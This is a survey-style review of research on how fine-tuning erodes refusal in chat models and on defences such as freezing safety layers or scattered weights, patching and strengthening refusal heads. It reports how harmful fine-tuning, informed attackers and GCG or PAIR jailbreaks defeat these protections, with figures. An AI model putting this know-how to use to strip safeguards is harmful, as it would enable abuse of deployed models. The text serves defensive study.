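Fine-tuning can make a chat model answer harmful requests even when none of the new training data are harmful. Li, Yao and colleagues, who reported the safety layers, propose freezing those layers during fine-tuning. In their tests on four small chat models, training the whole model on ordinary instructions raised the share of harmful requests it answered by an average of 25.53 percentage points, compared with 3.51 when the safety layers were frozen. The protection had largely failed by the time the researchers added 200 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, and they did not try to train around the frozen layers.

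### Refusal can weaken without harmful data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-chat for one pass over public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies that scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-chat. Fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset raised the shares to 23.9% and 12.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies. A company that offers fine-tuning cannot prevent this by filtering out harmful examples, because these datasets contain none.

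Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found the same problem in newer models. They trained the models on school mathematics problems and on database queries, and used a classifier to judge the replies to harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate before training and after 5 and 20 epochs (passes through the data).

| Model | Before | Maths, 5 epochs | Maths, 20 epochs | Code, 5 epochs | Code, 20 epochs |
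|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

Longer training generally improved the models at their new task, so a user who watched only the task score would have reason to keep training while refusal got worse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that mathematics training substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did.

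Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the damage may occur because the model forgets its safety training, or because learning to be more helpful conflicts with refusing. Zhang and colleagues give some evidence for a conflict. They found that the weight changes that would improve a model's task performance often point in a partly opposite direction to those that would preserve its refusals. Each training step that improves the model's mathematics may therefore undo a little of its safety training, which fits the steady rise in the table.

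### Which weights stay fixed

Li, Yao and colleagues call their method Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning, or SPPFT. Ordinary training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error on the new data. SPPFT skips this step for the safety layers. For the weights $\theta_l$ of layer $l$,

$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l - \eta\, m_l\, \nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}, \qquad m_l = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l \text{ is a safety layer}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

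where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In Llama-2-7b-chat, layers 6 to 14 keep all their attention and MLP weights, and the other 23 layers train as usual. The method also saves some computing, because the software has fewer weights to update.

The researchers expect this to work because they believe the earlier layers mostly process the wording of a sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the later layers work out meaning and compose an answer. A model could then learn a new task in its later layers without losing its ability to recognise harmful requests.

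In a test of part of this account, layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were copied into the base model, which had no safety training. On 100 harmful questions, the average rating for coherence and detail rose from 1.88 to 3.19 out of 5, and the hybrid model showed no tendency to refuse. When the first half of the chat model was copied instead, the rating rose only to 2.03. The later layers therefore account for much of an answer's quality but do not cause refusal by themselves, perhaps because they need a signal from the middle layers.

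A frozen layer's output can still change if its input changes. In Llama-2-7b-chat, layers 0 to 5 continue to train, so the frozen layer 6 receives different vectors. The late MLPs, which Weng and colleagues found contribute most to the refusal itself, can still be trained too.

It is also unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning damages a model's ability to recognize harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings selected with a proximity filter raised compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%, but the models could still detect those requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of refusal to a mechanism near the model's output. If these explanations apply to SPPFT's models, the method protects an ability that fine-tuning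 does not damage.

Freezing the safety layers could still help by keeping the harm signal stable. Lee and colleagues found that their probe scores drifted during harmful fine-tuning. This drift could stop later layers from refusing if they have learned to refuse only when the signal reaches a certain strength, and frozen middle layers might keep the signal closer to that strength. One could test this by measuring the drift in two copies of a model, one fine-tuned with SPPFT and the other with no layers frozen.

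### Results on data without harmful examples

Li, Yao and colleagues built three training sets from a public collection that mixes finance questions with general conversation:

- Ordinary data: 1,000 instructions and answers.
- Affirmative openings: 4,000 examples in which the answer begins with "Sure, the answer is".
- Trigger data: 1,500 ordinary examples and 1,500 in which a fixed phrase in the instruction goes with an affirmative opening.

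The affirmative openings contain no harmful content, but they train against refusal, because a model that has learned to begin with "Sure" is less likely to begin with "I cannot". The researchers trained each model on each data set for three passes. They then asked each model the 520 harmful questions in AdvBench and measured the harmful rate, the share it was willing to answer. Before fine-tuning, the four models averaged 2.79%.

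The table shows the average rise in percentage points. The last column is a control with the same share of weights frozen, but scattered through the network.

| Training data | Whole model trained | Safety layers frozen | Scattered weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.53 | 3.51 | 25.33 |
| Affirmative openings | 58.03 | 2.84 | 56.25 |
| Trigger | 57.74 | 4.23 | 56.30 |

The trigger figures are averages of the results for the individual models. The paper's text gives 57.93 and 4.42 instead, but the conclusion is the same. With trigger data from another collection, SPPFT limited the average rise to 3.74 points, so the result does not depend on the finance data.

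The full results for Llama-2-7b-chat show how the averages break down. Its harmful rate before training was 1.35%.

| Training data | Method | Harmful rate | GPT-4 harm score (1–5) | Task score (Rouge-L) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Whole model | 10.58% | 1.38 | 0.270 | 0.458 |
| Ordinary | SPPFT | 2.88% | 1.06 | 0.248 | 0.470 |
| Affirmative openings | Whole model | 58.85% | 3.26 | 0.270 | 0.378 |
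| Affirmative openings | SPPFT | 6.73% | 1.19 | 0.284 | 0.427 |
| Trigger | Whole model | 60.58% | 3.19 | 0.259 | 0.439 |
| Trigger | SPPFT | 5.58% | 1.20 | 0.265 | 0.447 |

Before training, the model answered 7 of the 520 harmful questions. After training on ordinary data, the SPPFT version answered 15 and the fully trained version answered 55. Chance could explain the increase from 7 to 15, but not the gap between 15 and 55. SPPFT helped more in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where full training on ordinary data raised the harmful rate from 5.77% to 44.42%, while SPPFT raised it to 9.62%. The models were trained with different learning rates, so these results do not show which one is most fragile.

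Rouge-L measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. If the reference is "interest rates rise when inflation rises" and the model writes "rates rise with inflation", the two share "rates", "rise" and "inflation" in order. Those are three quarters of the model's words and half of the reference's, which gives a score of 0.6. SPPFT scored lower than full training on ordinary data in Llama-2-7b-chat, but it scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons across all models and data sets.

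These scores suggest that freezing the layers did not stop the models from learning, but Rouge-L is a weak test because a correct answer in different words scores badly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model, SPPFT and full training were within half a point of each other for every model. A task with definite right answers, such as the mathematics problems that Zhang and colleagues used, would show more clearly whether freezing a quarter of the layers impairs learning.

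### Freezing the layers before or after the band

To test whether SPPFT works only because it trains fewer weights, Li, Yao and colleagues froze all the layers before the band, and separately all the layers after it. The table gives the harmful rates after training on affirmative openings.

| Model | No layers frozen | Layers before the band | Layers after the band | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
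| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.69% | 65.77% | 33.65% | 6.15% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 58.85% | 70.96% | 50.58% | 6.73% |
| gemma-2b-it | 54.04% | 57.88% | 44.42% | 6.35% |
| Phi-3-mini | 87.69% | 65.58% | 58.65% | 3.27% |

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing the 19 layers after the safety layers led to a harmful rate more than five times as high as freezing the 7 safety layers themselves. Which layers are frozen therefore matters more than how many. Freezing the early layers usually made the models less safe than freezing nothing. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, Llama-2-7b-chat had a harmful rate of 33.65% with the early layers frozen and 10.58% with nothing frozen, possibly because the remaining layers, including the safety layers, have to change more to fit the new data.

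These controls suggest that a region in the middle of the network is protective, but they provide little evidence about its exact edges. Freezing only part of the band protected less than freezing all of it, but a band shifted by two layers, such as 8 to 16, might work just as well. The edges also moved when Li, Su and colleagues repeated the search with other questions.

*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) repeats the comparison, freezing the same three groups of layers while training Llama-2-7b-chat to work with images.

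| Frozen layers | Attack success, text only | Attack success, text and images | Helpfulness with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Of the groups of layers tested here, only layers 6 to 14 made the model safer when frozen. In the original test, freezing the layers after the band had also helped a little. Freezing layers 6 to 14 did not reduce helpfulness, but the model still answered 41.3% of harmful text requests and nearly all of those that came with images. SPPFT may work less well than the original tests suggest when the new task differs greatly from ordinary conversation. Learning to use images probably changes the vectors entering the frozen layers much more than learning to answer finance questions does.

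### Freezing scattered weights

The weights in the scattered control come from a method by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They call these weights safety-critical neurons, although each is a single entry in a weight matrix. They score a weight $w$ by how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if they set the weight to zero, which they approximate as

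$$I(w) = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|.$$

They compute the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then take the top $q$% of weights for refusals and drop any that are also in the top $p$% for ordinary instructions. This filter matters because many weights serve both purposes. When they removed the top-scoring safety weights without filtering, the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat on general tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. With filtering, removing less than 3% of the weights pushed the attack success rate close to 1 while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

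If refusal depends on so few weights, freezing them might protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on small numbers of harmless Alpaca examples while freezing a growing share of the weights, starting with those most important for safety. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 AdvBench requests.

| Alpaca examples | No weights frozen | 9.61% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
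|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 52% | 38% | 34% | 23% |
| 50 | 91% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| 100 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 89% |

With 50 or more examples, freezing nearly half of the model's weights made no difference. The rates are far above the 16.1% that Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured after training the same model on Alpaca. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Wei and colleagues count every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The training settings probably differed too.

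Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. Li, Yao and colleagues, whose control experiment agrees with this result, suggest that some of the scattered weights matter more for understanding language than for safety. Freezing only half of a matrix also lets training change the layer's output through the other half, while a completely frozen layer's output changes only when its input does. Li, Su and colleagues found that this kind of scoring is also unstable, picking partly different weights when the harmful prompts change.

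Freezing individual weights sometimes helps. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze safety-relevant weights in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B before training it on a new task. Their harm measure, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, fell from 53.84 with no frozen weights to 33.95 with 10% frozen, 21.44 with 30% and 18.43 with 50% (lower is safer). This substantial improvement required freezing a larger part of the model than the safety layers of Llama-2-7b-chat occupy, and some of the damage remained.

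### When some of the data are harmful

Users may also upload harmful examples among ordinary ones, by accident or on purpose. Li, Yao and colleagues trained two of the models on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 50, 100 or 200 harmful ones, which they call harmful rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. They compared SPPFT with Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the user's data and on safety examples, and limits how far the weights can move.

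| Model | Method | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Whole model | 26.0% | 53.7% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Lisa | 20.7% | 41.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | SPPFT | 7.9% | 25.6% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Whole model | 59.4% | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | Lisa | 41.9% | 61.3% | 87.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | SPPFT | 8.1% | 23.3% | 78.8% |

SPPFT gave the lowest harmful rate in every case. With 5% harmful data, it prevented about 73% of the rise in harmful rate in Llama-2-7b-chat and 88% in Phi-3-mini. With 20%, it prevented only 27% of the rise in Llama-2-7b-chat and 20% in Phi-3-mini, and both models answered most harmful requests. The researchers present these results as evidence that SPPFT defends against harmful data, but the protection was already failing at 20%.

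A likely reason is that harmful examples train the unfrozen layers to answer requests that the frozen layers still mark as harmful. A few such examples among many ordinary ones put little training pressure on the later layers to change their response to that signal, but 200 put enough pressure on them to change it.

Li, Yao and colleagues assume that a fine-tuning service would filter out openly malicious data before training. But in 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that three moderation tools flagged only 17% to 27% of the harmful answers in a set of 100 training examples. GPT-4, as a judge, gave all 100 examples the highest harm score. A service with a weak filter could therefore let through training sets like the ones in the last column.

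### An uploader who does not know which layers are frozen

The researchers describe two settings for SPPFT. In one, people download a model and freeze the safety layers themselves because they want to adapt it without weakening its refusals. In the other, a company fine-tunes the model for its customers and freezes the layers for them. A customer may design a data set to weaken refusal, but does not know where the safety layers are and cannot see or change the weights or control the training.

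None of the SPPFT experiments includes an attacker who knows which layers are frozen and chooses the data or training settings to work around them. The closest is a test with reverse preference training, which teaches a model to prefer harmful answers. Freezing the safety layers cut the harmful rate from 41.6% to 10.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by more than half in the other three models. When Lee and colleagues later tested attackers who knew which layers were frozen, SPPFT did much worse.

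The experiments also did not vary the length of training. All the runs on harmless data used three epochs and at most 4,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues did not test SPPFT, but the four other defences they tried during fine-tuning all weakened as training continued. With Lisa, for example, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 14.8% after 5 epochs of training on database queries to 32.4% after 20. SPPFT might weaken too, because the layers around the frozen band change with every training step.

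## Does freezing work against deliberate harmful fine-tuning?

Freezing layers can protect a chat model when a few harmful examples slip into its training data, but it does not stop someone from deliberately removing the model's refusals. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested an attacker who knows which layers are frozen and fine-tunes only the remaining layers of a public chat model on up to 100 harmful examples. After 100 examples, six models that had refused more than 90% of harmful requests refused almost none, even though at least half of each model's layers were frozen.

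The six models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B (which shares Llama's pre-training), OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B.

### The depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues first looked for the layers that a defender would want to freeze. They fine-tuned each model on harmful examples with every layer open, then used activation patching between the intact model and the damaged one:

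1. Run both models on the same harmful request.
2. At one layer, overwrite the damaged model's vectors with the intact model's, and keep doing so for every new word of the reply.
3. Let the damaged model's remaining layers finish the computation, and check whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Repeat at other layers.

The patch discards the output of the layers up to that point, but the layers above it stay damaged. If refusal returns, the upper layers can still turn an intact signal into a refusal.

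Let $R(\ell)$ be the share of requests refused with the patch at layer $\ell$, and $R_{\max}$ the share refused with the patch at the last layer. The recovery depth is the first measured layer at which refusal reaches half of that maximum:

$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\max}\}.$$

If the maximum is 94%, the recovery depth is the first layer at which the patched model refuses at least 47% of requests.

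Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a patch at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests, a patch at layer 15 on 77% to 91%, and a patch at layer 18 on 90% to 93%. The recovery depth was layer 15 in all three training runs, even with the threshold set at a quarter or three quarters of the maximum. In the other models, it was between about half and four fifths of the way through the network. In all six models, the average recovery depth was the same after 50 harmful examples as after 100. The main searches sampled only eight layers per model, so each depth is accurate to within three to five layers.

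Copying in any foreign vector might turn a harmful answer into a stock refusal, so the researchers also copied in the intact model's state from a different request. In Llama-3.1-8B, a state from a harmless request produced refusals at most 10% of the time. A state from a different harmful request produced about half of the maximum recovery in the middle layers. Recovery therefore depends on what the copied state encodes, including which request it came from.

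### Freezing every layer up to that depth

The patching result suggests defending the model by freezing every layer up to the recovery depth, so that the signal arriving there stays intact. Lee and colleagues did this and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that each model explicitly refused, as a range over three training runs.

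| Model | Frozen layers | Intact model | Attack, nothing frozen | Attack, layers frozen | Attack, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 1–4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 6–7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 2–7% |
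| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The researchers chose one boundary per model from an earlier set of runs, and in OLMo-2-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, some later unrestricted runs recovered one or two layers above it. In the other four models, the boundary covered the recovery depth of every unrestricted run used for comparison, and refusal still collapsed.

Freezing the lower layers can fail even though patching their intact signal back into a fine-tuned model restored refusal, because fine-tuning can still change the upper layers. Suppose a model refuses when a signal of harm from its lower layers exceeds a threshold in its upper layers, and the intact model has a signal of 10 and a threshold of 5. Unrestricted fine-tuning might cut the signal to 2 and raise the threshold to 6. Copying the intact signal back gives 10 against 6, so the model refuses again and the damage appears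 to lie in the lower layers. If the defender freezes those layers, the signal stays at 10, but training can raise the threshold to 12, so the model stops refusing. The patching test could not predict this because its upper layers came from a training run that could also change the lower ones.

The weight changes in Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the model, the total change to its weights fell to 55% of that in the unrestricted attack, but the average change to each unfrozen matrix rose to 157%.

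### The published safety layers do no better

The defence in that test differs from SPPFT, which freezes a band of middle layers and leaves the layers below it trainable. Lee and colleagues therefore tested the four bands that Li, Yao and colleagues had published, using the same four models. They kept the original freezing method but trained on 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze an equally wide band of higher layers.

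| Model | Published band | Intact model | Attack, nothing frozen | Attack, published band frozen | Attack, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the published band helped most in gemma-2b-it, which still refused 12% to 19% of requests. The control did better than the band in one of the three gemma runs and better overall in Llama-2-7b-chat. The location of the frozen layers made no clear difference here, although it had mattered a lot in the 2024 tests on ordinary data.

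The failure is unlikely to come from freezing slightly wrong layers. Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the edges of these bands, but freezing all of layers 0 to 17 in Llama-3.1-8B also failed, and that region would cover a band whose edges were off by several layers.

### Where the damage moves

Lee and colleagues measured the recovery depth again in Llama-3.1-8B, with the frozen region ending at different layers, to find out what the restricted attack had changed. The table gives the result for each of three training runs.

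| Frozen layers | Recovery depth |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Some of this shift is inevitable because frozen layers compute the same thing in both models. A patch there changes nothing, so the recovery depth must lie above the boundary if refusal returns at all. The method does not determine how far above the boundary it lies, though. Freezing layers 0 to 5 left the recovery depth at 15, so the damage does not simply move to the first unfrozen layer. Freezing layers 0 to 17 moved the recovery depth to layer 27 or 28, ten layers above the boundary, and patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost nothing.

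The researchers then patched in the opposite direction, copying the damaged model's state into the intact one. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this cut refusals from about 94% to zero. Copying from a Llama model they had fine-tuned on harmless data left refusals at 70% to 85%, so inserting another model's state explains only a small part of the drop.

The shift was smaller in the other models, where the recovery depth ended up two to nine layers above the boundary. With only the last layer trainable, the attack removed almost all explicit refusals from Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, but OLMo-2-7B kept refusing 66% to 73% of requests and OLMo-2-13B 90% to 96%. Freezing all but one layer therefore works as a defence for those two models, at least against 100 examples, but a user's own task would have to be learned in that same layer. Freezing a band in the middle is a weaker defence, because leaving four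 layers trainable at the bottom was enough to remove most refusals in all six models.

### What freezing does achieve

With fewer harmful examples, freezing up to the recovery depth protected several of the models. The table shows explicit refusals on AdvBench after these smaller attacks. The number of examples varies because some models stop refusing more easily than others.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Layers frozen | Matched control |
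|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

With the layers frozen, Llama and OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all their refusals, while the controls did much worse, so in these two models it matters which layers the defender freezes. In Yi, the control did nearly as well as the freeze, so the test does not show whether location mattered. OLMo-2-13B kept refusing after 5 and 10 harmful examples even with nothing frozen. Llama's protection held at 10 harmful examples but had collapsed by 25.

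A customer is more likely to accidentally upload ordinary data with some harmful material in it than to accidentally upload only harmful examples. Lee and colleagues tested such a mixture by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples with layers 0 to 17 frozen.

| Harmful share | Explicit refusals, nothing frozen | Explicit refusals, layers frozen | Judged unsafe, nothing frozen | Judged unsafe, layers frozen |
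|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

When 5% of the training data was harmful, freezing the layers preserved most refusals, and the model still learned the customer's task. Its average error in predicting held-out reference answers fell from 1.94 before training to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 when nothing was frozen. At 15%, most of the protection was gone, so anyone who can choose the share of harmful data can get past it.

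The last two columns are ratings from Llama-Guard-3, by which freezing helped even where explicit refusals had vanished. After the attack with 100 harmful examples, it rated 89% to 95% of OLMo-2-13B's replies unsafe with nothing frozen, and 23% to 63% with the layers frozen. The difference was small in Llama-3.1-8B, with 94% to 98% rated unsafe with nothing frozen and 89% to 92% with the layers frozen. The matched control showed almost none of this benefit.

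The two scorers disagree because many replies from the frozen models contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful help. Across the six models, 535 of 1,800 replies were of this kind, compared with 131 when nothing was frozen. Most of the 535 were fluent, and 360 included a legal or ethical warning. Asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama model replied that creating one is highly illegal and unethical. A human reader would probably call that a refusal, but the phrase matcher did not. "Refusal near zero" therefore somewhat overstates the loss of refusal, especially in OLMo-2-13B, where such replies made up more than half of the total. Even so, the frozen models gave far more unsafe replies than the intact ones, whose replies Llama-Guard rated unsafe at most 9% of the time.

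### Why the 2024 figures look better

Lee and colleagues describe the earlier SPPFT tests as using backdoor or ordinary data, which overlooks the mixed-data test by Li, Yao and colleagues. In that test, Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3-mini answered only about a quarter of harmful questions after training with the safety layers frozen on data that included 100 harmful examples. In the 2026 test, with the same layers frozen and 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-chat refused at most 10% of requests and Phi-3-mini at most 5%.

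One difference between the two results is that harmful examples made up about a tenth of the training data in 2024 but all of it in 2026, when no ordinary examples diluted their effect.

The same percentage also represents different numbers of harmful examples in the two studies. A harmful share of 5% meant 50 examples in the 2024 test but only 5 in the 2026 mixed test. However, the 2024 attack was much weaker per example. With nothing frozen, 50 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones made Llama-2-7b-chat answer only about a quarter of harmful questions, while 5 among 100 left Llama-3.1-8B refusing at most 10%. Because the models and training settings also differ, neither the number of harmful examples nor their share is enough by itself to predict when freezing will fail.

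Finally, Li, Yao and colleagues counted the questions a model was willing to answer, whereas Lee and colleagues counted explicit refusals. A reply that merely calls the request illegal lowers the refusal count but may not raise the count of questions answered.

Both groups found that freezing protects against small amounts of harmful data, but that the protection breaks down as the amount grows. In 2024, the frozen Llama-2-7b-chat's average harm score, rated by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.25 with 50 harmful examples to 1.86 with 100 and 3.61 with 200. To find out where the breakdown occurs, researchers would need to vary the number of harmful examples and their share of the data separately in the same model, and score every reply with both methods.

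### Finding a behaviour and defending it

The patching experiment correctly located a depth from which an intact signal restores refusal, but freezing the layers up to that depth did not preserve refusal. Researchers who edit facts in language models had already encountered a similar problem. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layer where a fact seems to be stored is the best place to change it.

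They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, GPT-J continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original vectors in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability came back:

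$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If restoring the vectors around some layer brings the probability back to 0.5, the effect is about 0.54, and we would conclude that this part of the model carries much of the fact.

The researchers then edited one layer's MLP weights to make the model give a false answer. The edit did not work best where the tracing effect was largest. At layer 6, the default for their editing method, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

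Most of the variation behind these percentages probably comes from the last layer's poor results, because edits succeeded more than 96% of the time, on average, at every other measured layer. That left little for tracing to explain. But the uniform success matters more for defence than the correlation. If an edit to almost any layer can change a model's output about a fact, protecting the layer where tracing locates the fact would not prevent that change.

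Defending a model against harmful fine-tuning is harder than editing it, because a defender has to block every layer where a change could work, while an editor needs only one. Patching cannot identify all of these layers, because it shows only which states are enough to restore a behaviour in one particular damaged model. The shift in Llama's recovery depth is the most direct evidence so far that fine-tuning creates new pathways around frozen weights, as Wei and colleagues suspected.

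Other limits on training run into the same redundancy. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a test that left every weight trainable but limited how far the weights as a whole could move from their original values. During harmful fine-tuning, the model's harmfulness rose sharply while its distance from the original stayed nearly constant. This is possible because a model with billions of weights can change in a vast number of ways while staying the same distance from its starting point. Fine-tuning could also get around limits on the direction of each training step and on the model's internal vectors.

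### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that does not depend on location. The change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. Removing the two strongest patterns after a short harmful fine-tune brought refusals back to 76% to 100% in four models, while removing two random ones never brought them above 26%. But on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary variations in training cut the repair's effect to as little as about a third, and an attacker who knew of the repair defeated it completely.

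From the failures of both defences, the researchers draw five checks that a defence based on locating something inside a model should pass:

1. Test it against an attacker who knows how it works. Both freezing and the repair ended at 0% refusals in such tests.
2. Report the range in which it works, including the dose at which it fails. In Llama, freezing held at five harmful examples and failed well before a hundred.
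3. Measure refusals of harmless requests too. One repair, which added the refusal direction back to a Qwen model's activations, brought refusals of harmful requests to 98%, but the model then refused 66% of harmless ones.
4. Compare it with an equally strong but untargeted intervention. A repair modelled on Safe LoRA, which keeps only the part of a weight change that fits the original safety training, did no better against the informed attackers than simply shrinking the whole change to the same size.
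5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector that the researchers calibrated on 75 harmless fine-tunes flagged only 3 of 14 cases in which the repair had failed.

The 2024 tests of SPPFT included some of these checks. They used several amounts of harmful data and included controls that froze other layers, but they did not include an attacker who knew about the defense or measure how many harmless requests the model refused after fine-tuning.

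Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 tests also have limits. Every attack used the same kind of training and at most 100 harmful examples, all from one collection. The six models come from only four families, and the researchers excluded a Mistral model because it refused too few harmful requests to begin with. One successful attack is enough to show that freezing is insecure, so these limits hardly weaken that finding.

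These limitations matter more for the claim that the damage relocates. The researchers varied the frozen boundary fully only in Llama-3.1-8B and tested one boundary in each of the other models. Single-layer patching also gives only an upper limit on where the damage lies. If patching layer 15 restores refusal, something went wrong at or below layer 15, but the result does not identify which layer.

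## What other protections use the located components?

Besides freezing layers, researchers have used the located parts of a model to strengthen refusal, spread it over more attention heads, screen training data and restrict what training can change. Several of these methods made models much harder to jailbreak or slowed the loss of refusal during fine-tuning. Most of the tests involve an attacker who can only send prompts or upload training data. Once the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the model without these protections. Lee and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from six models this way, using 100 harmful examples.

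### Strengthening the heads and neurons behind refusal

To make a model safer, Chu and colleagues scale up what their detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons add to the residual stream. With $W_o$ for a head's output matrix and $w_n$ for the vector that a neuron writes, the edit is

$$W_o \leftarrow 2\,W_o, \qquad w_n \leftarrow 1.5\,w_n.$$

In some models the researchers strengthened only the heads. A refusal head that added 3 units towards refusal now adds 6, if its input stays the same. The edit needs no training and doesn't change the model's speed.

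The main test used GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of text to the request and keeps changing it until the model complies. GCG needs the model's gradients, so the attacker must have the weights. Strings rebuilt against the strengthened models worked much better than strings built against the original ones. With all three groups of components strengthened, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe replies to 89% of requests with the original strings and 70% with the rebuilt ones. For Mistral-7B the figures were 87% and 62%, and for Guanaco-7B they were 45% and 18%.

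The average share of safe replies rose from 43.2% to 69.7% even against rebuilt strings. The table shows each model before and after strengthening. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. The last column gives refusals of 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Safe replies, rebuilt GCG | Safe replies, PAIR | Harmless prompts refused |
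|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% → 98% | 94% → 96% | 38.8% → 45.3% |
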